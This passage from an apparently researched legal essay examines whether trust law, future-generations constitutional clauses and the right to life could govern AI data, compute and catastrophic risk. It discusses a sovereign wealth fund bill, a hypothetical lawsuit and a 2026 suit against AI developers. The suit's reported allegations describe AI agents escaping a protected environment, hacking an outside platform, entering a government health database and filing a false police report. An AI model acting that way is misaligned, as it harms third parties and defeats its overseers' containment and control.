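- Public agencies can pool machines. The US National AI Research Resource, which a federal task force designed in 2023, would give researchers access to publicly funded computing and data. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking does something similar with supercomputers across Europe, and since 2024 its remit has included "AI Factories" for training models.
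- Hospitals and other institutions can train one model together while each keeps its data and does its share of the computing on its own machines. This is called federated learning, and a consortium agreement governs it.
- Researchers can build a model on a borrowed public machine. The BigScience workshop trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a supercomputer that its public owners made available, and released it under a licence restricting some uses.

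None of these has a trustee who serves the public. In Garrido-Merchán's table of legal forms, the data trust is the only one of the ten types listed as a trust, and its trustee serves the people who contributed the data. Agencies, contracts, foundations and licences govern the compute arrangements. A court can sometimes make an agency obey the statute that created it, but it does so under ordinary administrative law, not trust law.

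Garrido-Merchán calls the American scheme a "quasi-commons" because administrators, not users, decide who gets computing time. A legislature could still turn a public supercomputer into trust property fairly easily, since the state already owns it. But a few private organisations control most of the computing power needed for the largest models.

### The state as shareholder

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the federal government half the equity of any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, large models or advanced robotics. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, according to *An End to AI Competition?* by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the plan.

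The bill uses much of the language of trusts, declaring AI "a public resource" built from humanity's collective knowledge and putting the shares in a "trust fund". But in federal budgeting, a trust fund is an account set aside for a purpose, and the name alone does not make the government a fiduciary. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, which would resemble the old ban on alienating trust property. The bill's clause on payouts is narrower, providing only that payouts must not require the sale of shares.

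The Senate bill's duties are more substantial than its labels. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. But the bill does not rank the goals, which can conflict. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists a seat for an AI safety expert, but the bill's text calls only for experience in developing, deploying or governing AI.

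Ownership also changes what the government stands to gain. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5 per cent of the fund's value could start at more than $1,000 a person. A commission that stopped a dangerous but profitable project might reduce everyone's payout. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the state would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's board seats to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

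The bill forbids spending the fund on bailouts, which answers part of Kimball's objection, but the temptation to go easy on a company that is doing well remains. Pennsylvania's legislators gave in to a similar temptation with the state's gas revenue. Sanders answers that votes inside the company would let the public slow AI down, and an owner can indeed refuse a project without first proving it illegal. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although President Trump had also talked about giving the public a stake in AI companies.

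### How far the analogy holds

Unlike water drawn from a lake, a dataset is not used up when someone copies it. Huq replies that judges put resources in trust because they fear purely private use will spoil them, and that misuse of data spoils the society around it. That is a reasonable argument for regulating data, but it changes the trust from a rule about conserving a resource into a rule about the harm people do with it. Copying also weakens the remedy. Illinois could take back its harbour, but a court that recovers a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Chips are more like water, because a chip running one job is not available for another.

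Data and chips are man-made, while the classic trust resources are natural. Huq thinks this difference is easy to exaggerate, since the bed of Lake Michigan was valuable because of the commercial investment next to it, and people socialised long before companies moved their conversations online. This argument works fairly well for records of human behaviour, but not for chips, which companies designed, manufactured and sold.

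The next difficulty is compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Huq argues that no payment is due, because American law mostly leaves raw data unowned. He relies on *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court refused copyright protection to the listings in a telephone directory. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the same court had held that a pesticide maker's research data could count as property if state law protected it as a trade secret, and a ride-hailing company could try the same argument for its own data. Huq's argument is even harder to apply to the books, pictures and code used to train AI models, since many of them are under copyright.

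The problem is worse for chips because, unlike the Chicago harbour, a private company's chips never belonged to the state, so a government that wanted title to them would normally have to buy them. In most cases it could regulate their use without paying, but it would not need to call them trust property to do that.

Both resources also cross borders. Huq proposes that a city's rules follow its data wherever a company stores it, and that storing the data in a place with conflicting rules count as a breach of the trust. He compares this to a 2018 Supreme Court decision that let South Dakota tax sales by retailers in other states. The comparison is plausible for companies that want customers in the city, but it gives the city no power over a foreign developer that does no business there, or over chips in another country.

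### Fair shares and catastrophe

Most of these proposals aim to share the wealth from AI more fairly. Control over data seems poorly suited to the separate aim of preventing mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The trust proposed by Chan and colleagues could require audits and restrict how customers use a model. It would also pay for training data that makes models safer, since each company has a reason to leave that expense to its competitors. These measures could prevent some misuse, but they bind only developers who need the trust's data, and a trust funded by royalties has a financial incentive to see models sold widely.

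Computing power is easier to control than data. Garrido-Merchán cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that governments can detect large computing clusters, measure them and deny people access to them, and that only a handful of firms control chip manufacturing. Cloud companies could keep records of what their customers run and cut off those who break the rules. A government with these powers might find a dangerous training run and stop it, but it could get the powers through ordinary legislation, without a trust. Making computing power trust property would add something only if it obliged the government to use those powers or kept it from bargaining them away.

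The aims of widening access and preventing catastrophe can also conflict. Public computing pools exist to give more people access, and the first restriction on Sax's list was that trust property stay open to the general public. That restriction suits a beach, but a trust meant to prevent a catastrophe would have to keep most people, and sometimes the government, away from the most dangerous systems. Chan and colleagues imagine ministers pressing the data trust to help build a model for the intelligence services, despite the board's worries about privacy. An independent board with a duty to the public would at least have legal grounds to refuse.

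## Trusteeship and the prevention of an AI catastrophe

A broader kind of trusteeship avoids the question of who owns the data or the chips, because the property held in trust is the planet. In 1984 Edith Brown Weiss, an American scholar of international law, proposed a "planetary trust", in which humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations. She offered it as a principle for international law, and the trustee is a whole generation rather than a state government. Each generation benefits from what it inherits and must pass the planet on to later generations in no worse condition than it received it.

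*Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (Weiss 2024) argues that the trust already covers anything that can affect the planet's sustainability, but that its scope should explicitly name newer dangers, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. The paper mentions AI only briefly and does not specify what the duty would require of a government whose companies are training dangerous models.

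Weiss discusses courts at length, including the Indian Supreme Court's 2014 decision to make a trust fund for future generations a condition of iron mining in Goa. But most of her recommendations for the future are institutional. She wants a declaration of commitment to future generations, an ombudsperson who could investigate complaints and intervene in legal proceedings on their behalf, and perhaps a UN commission on the future. Her most useful idea for AI may be the "intergenerational assessment", a study of how a decision would affect later generations, modelled on environmental impact assessments. She admits that such institutions face political difficulties. Israel no longer has a parliamentary ombudsperson for future generations, and France's council for their rights was short-lived.

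The UN Trusteeship Council supervised former colonies on their way to self-government and suspended its work in 1994, after the last of them, Palau, became independent. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited states to turn the Council into a forum that would deliberate on behalf of succeeding generations. The forum would advise on long-term global risks but could not issue binding orders. Even so, a new mandate would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers.

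In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo) describes this as the first time that countries around the world had debated what a commitment to future generations involves. As a General Assembly text, the Declaration does not bind states, and nobody can sue to enforce it. The assembly dealt with AI in a separate document, the Global Digital Compact, and Yusuf and colleagues found that nobody had yet tried to connect the two. Weiss had warned before the vote that a declaration can be "an empty document" unless states implement it.

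### Constitutions and the right to life

National constitutions can have more force. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) found that 81 of 196 constitutions (41 per cent) referred to future generations. JESC (2025), a Jesuit policy centre in Brussels, found commitments to protect future generations in the constitutions of 15 of the 27 EU members.

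Far fewer of these provisions allow anyone to sue. Groppi, in *Sustainability and Constitutions*, studied an overlapping group of 67 constitutions that mention sustainability and found that the vast majority do so in general terms that need legislation or court rulings to take effect. Papua New Guinea's constitution lists the use of natural resources "in trust for future generations" among national goals that courts mostly cannot enforce. Austria's 2013 sustainability provision gives individuals no right to sue. Germany is an exception, since its constitutional court treated the future generations clause as enforceable in *Neubauer*, as the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog explains. But the clause is in an article about the environment, and a German court would have to stretch it to cover a misaligned AI system.

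*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. This argument requires neither trust property nor a clause about future generations. It combines the right to life with the precautionary principle. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse postponing action against serious or irreversible harm.

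States' duty to prevent an AI catastrophe rests on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a human being, because the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. The duty can also extend across borders. Human rights law does not bind private companies directly, but states must supervise companies' dangerous activities, for example through licensing. Under the precautionary principle, not knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is does not justify inaction.

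Precaution is the weaker of the two rules. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute whether it applies outside environmental law, and whether it requires states to act or only excuses them when they do. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. The committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage and climate change, so extending it to AI is an inference by Druzin and colleagues.

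One of their precedents, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), is also less helpful in one respect. The committee considered a threat from rising seas that was ten to fifteen years away, but it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same argument about AI, although the argument is weaker if the danger might arrive suddenly.

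The argument is also hardest to enforce in the United States and China, where it matters most. The United States has ratified the treaty but does not let individuals complain to the committee, and it has declared that the treaty's rights are not directly enforceable in its own courts. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### A hypothetical claim against a government

No court appears to have decided a public trust claim about catastrophic AI risk. The case below applies the harbour, water and climate rulings to invented facts, and its conclusions are inferences, not holdings or any scholar's proposal.

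Suppose a US state grants permits and tax breaks for a data centre where a company plans to have AI systems design their own successors. The company's safety staff put the chance of permanently losing control of these successors at 5 per cent. State officials have seen the estimate but do not consider it. Residents, including some children, sue the state for breach of trust.

The residents need to name some trust property. If the data centre draws its cooling water from a river, the Mono Lake ruling might help them, but only with a case about water. An AI catastrophe could kill most of the people in the state without harming its rivers or fish. Climate change, by contrast, damages traditional trust property, which is why the trial judge in *Juliana* could rely on the territorial sea.

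The residents could instead argue that AI itself, or the computing power behind it, is trust property. One problem is that a private company owns it. Another is that a trustee's job is to preserve the property, and here the property is the source of the danger. The climate plaintiffs' request fit that job, because they wanted the government to protect the atmosphere from pollution.

They have a better argument about duty. A permit does not give away a harbour, but Justice Field also wrote that a legislature cannot give away its successors' discretion. If people permanently lost control of AI systems that ran the economy and the armed forces, later legislatures would have no discretion left, which would be a much larger abdication than the one Illinois attempted in 1869. A judge would still have to accept that Field's reasoning extends beyond land and water, and that risking this outcome is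 as much a breach as choosing it.

The residents could make a more modest claim, based on Mono Lake, that officials must weigh the danger before issuing permits and keep it under review afterwards. That might succeed in California or Hawaii if the court accepted that some trust property was involved. It would probably fail in Oregon, whose supreme court found no affirmative duty in its climate case.

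Plaintiffs in an AI case would find it harder to show injury than the climate plaintiffs did, some of whom had already had to leave their homes. Nobody has yet suffered a permanent loss of human control, and if it happens there may be no working court to hear the complaint. A federal judge would require an imminent injury and would probably dismiss the case. Some state courts, such as Alaska's, are more generous about standing.

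The residents have an easier case than climate plaintiffs in one respect, because they can sue for themselves and need not represent the unborn. Much climate damage will fall on people born long after the lawsuit, while many of those who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within the lifetimes of people now living. This may help the residents, since an extinction would leave no future generation to count as injured.

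The judge would then have to decide how to treat the 5 per cent. In a climate case, scientists can measure the warming so far, but estimates of catastrophic AI risk are judgements about something that has never happened. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows serious concern among experts, but it does not give a court a probability.

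The residents would have to prove that the risk is real and too large to ignore, but not that a catastrophe is likely. If losing control killed all eight billion people, a 5 per cent chance would mean 400 million expected deaths, and even a chance of one in ten thousand would mean 800,000. A court might therefore not need to choose between the experts, unless it believed those who put the risk at practically zero.

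Causation would remain a problem even then, because the company could move the project to another state, or a foreign rival could build the same system. Every tonne of carbon dioxide emissions a state prevents reduces warming slightly, but stopping one AI project might achieve nothing if a competitor finishes a similar one a month later. Judge Staton's argument in *Juliana* that delay has value would help the residents, provided someone used the extra time to make the systems safer.

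Finally, the residents need an order that the court can supervise. Climate plaintiffs could ask for a yearly percentage cut in emissions, tied to a carbon dioxide concentration that scientists consider safe. AI has no agreed equivalent. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but this threshold doesn't measure danger directly, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

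A judge who wanted to avoid setting a safety standard could suspend the permits until officials had assessed the danger and published their reasons. A court could supervise this order much more easily than an energy plan. The order resembles both Sax's preferred remedy and Weiss's intergenerational assessment, and it seems to be the most these residents could win. The state could still consider the risk and decide to take it.

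### Suing the companies instead

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

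- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the health or comfort of a community. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously researching such systems.

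The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges that an agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and that another filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the defendants' leaders on what might happen in the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

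This approach avoids several of the obstacles in the hypothetical case. Because the plaintiffs are suing the companies that build the systems, they don't need to identify trust property or show that government had a duty to act. The alleged hacks are present harms. The executives' estimates would also be harder for the companies to dismiss as speculation than for a state, because the warnings came from the companies' own chief executives.

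The plaintiffs' own claimed injury is that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its resources to counter an unfair practice.

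The suit faces other obstacles. The judge would have to decide whether future models are dangerous enough to ban, and what makes one model "more capable" than another. Past hacks might justify an order about security but not a freeze on development. An injunction would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. California courts can also decline unfair competition claims that would require them to settle complex economic policy, a reason similar to the one the federal appeals court gave in *Juliana*. The suit would not establish a duty to future generations, although they would benefit if it succeeded.

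No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

State governments have made similar demands. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. These states are acting roughly as a trustee would, but they chose to sue, and nobody could have used the public trust doctrine to make them do so.

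### Judges, rivals and the cost of delay

Many people will doubt that judges should decide these questions. AI researchers disagree about the risks, the technology changes faster than courts can hear appeals, and a mistaken order could do great damage. Supporters can reply that judges regularly hear disputed expert evidence, and that a court can require officials to study a danger without ranking the experts. The European Court of Human Rights lets governments choose how they protect life but still checks whether they have a working system of regulation. This reply supports a court order to assess the risk, but it does little to justify a judge deciding whether a particular model may exist.

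The more serious difficulty is that the government, as trustee, may itself be competing to develop AI. According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration had declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation partly because it feared falling behind China. A private trustee with such a conflict of interest might have to step aside, but a court cannot replace the federal government. Officials could also argue that they are competing for the beneficiaries' sake, because a rival's AI might be worse. American judges rarely second-guess such claims about national security.

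Weiss answers that countries should treat protecting the planet as a shared security interest, though she concedes that they will not cooperate while they see the contest as zero-sum. Druzin and colleagues think precaution itself requires cooperation. They cite a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant in which an international tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks. Exchanging information is a much smaller step than halting a race between great powers. A more practical reply may be that there are many trustees, including state governments. A state with no AI industry of its own has less reason to race, and the suits by Florida and the eight other states show that some will act while the federal government holds back.

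If AI could cure diseases and make future people much richer, a trustee who delays it deprives some beneficiaries of those gains. John McGinnis, a law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial while its existential risks are speculative. Trust law gives some support to this objection to delay. Pennsylvania's supreme court required the trustee to be impartial between the living and the unborn, and a sick person who dies during a pause cannot be compensated later.

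The usual reply is that extinction, unlike a pause, is irreversible. Druzin and colleagues add that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, though he would still have regulators choose the cheapest measures that work. For people not yet born, medicine that is ten years behind is a much smaller loss than never being born. For people who are old or ill now, the comparison is closer and depends heavily on how large the risk is and whether the pause would reduce it.
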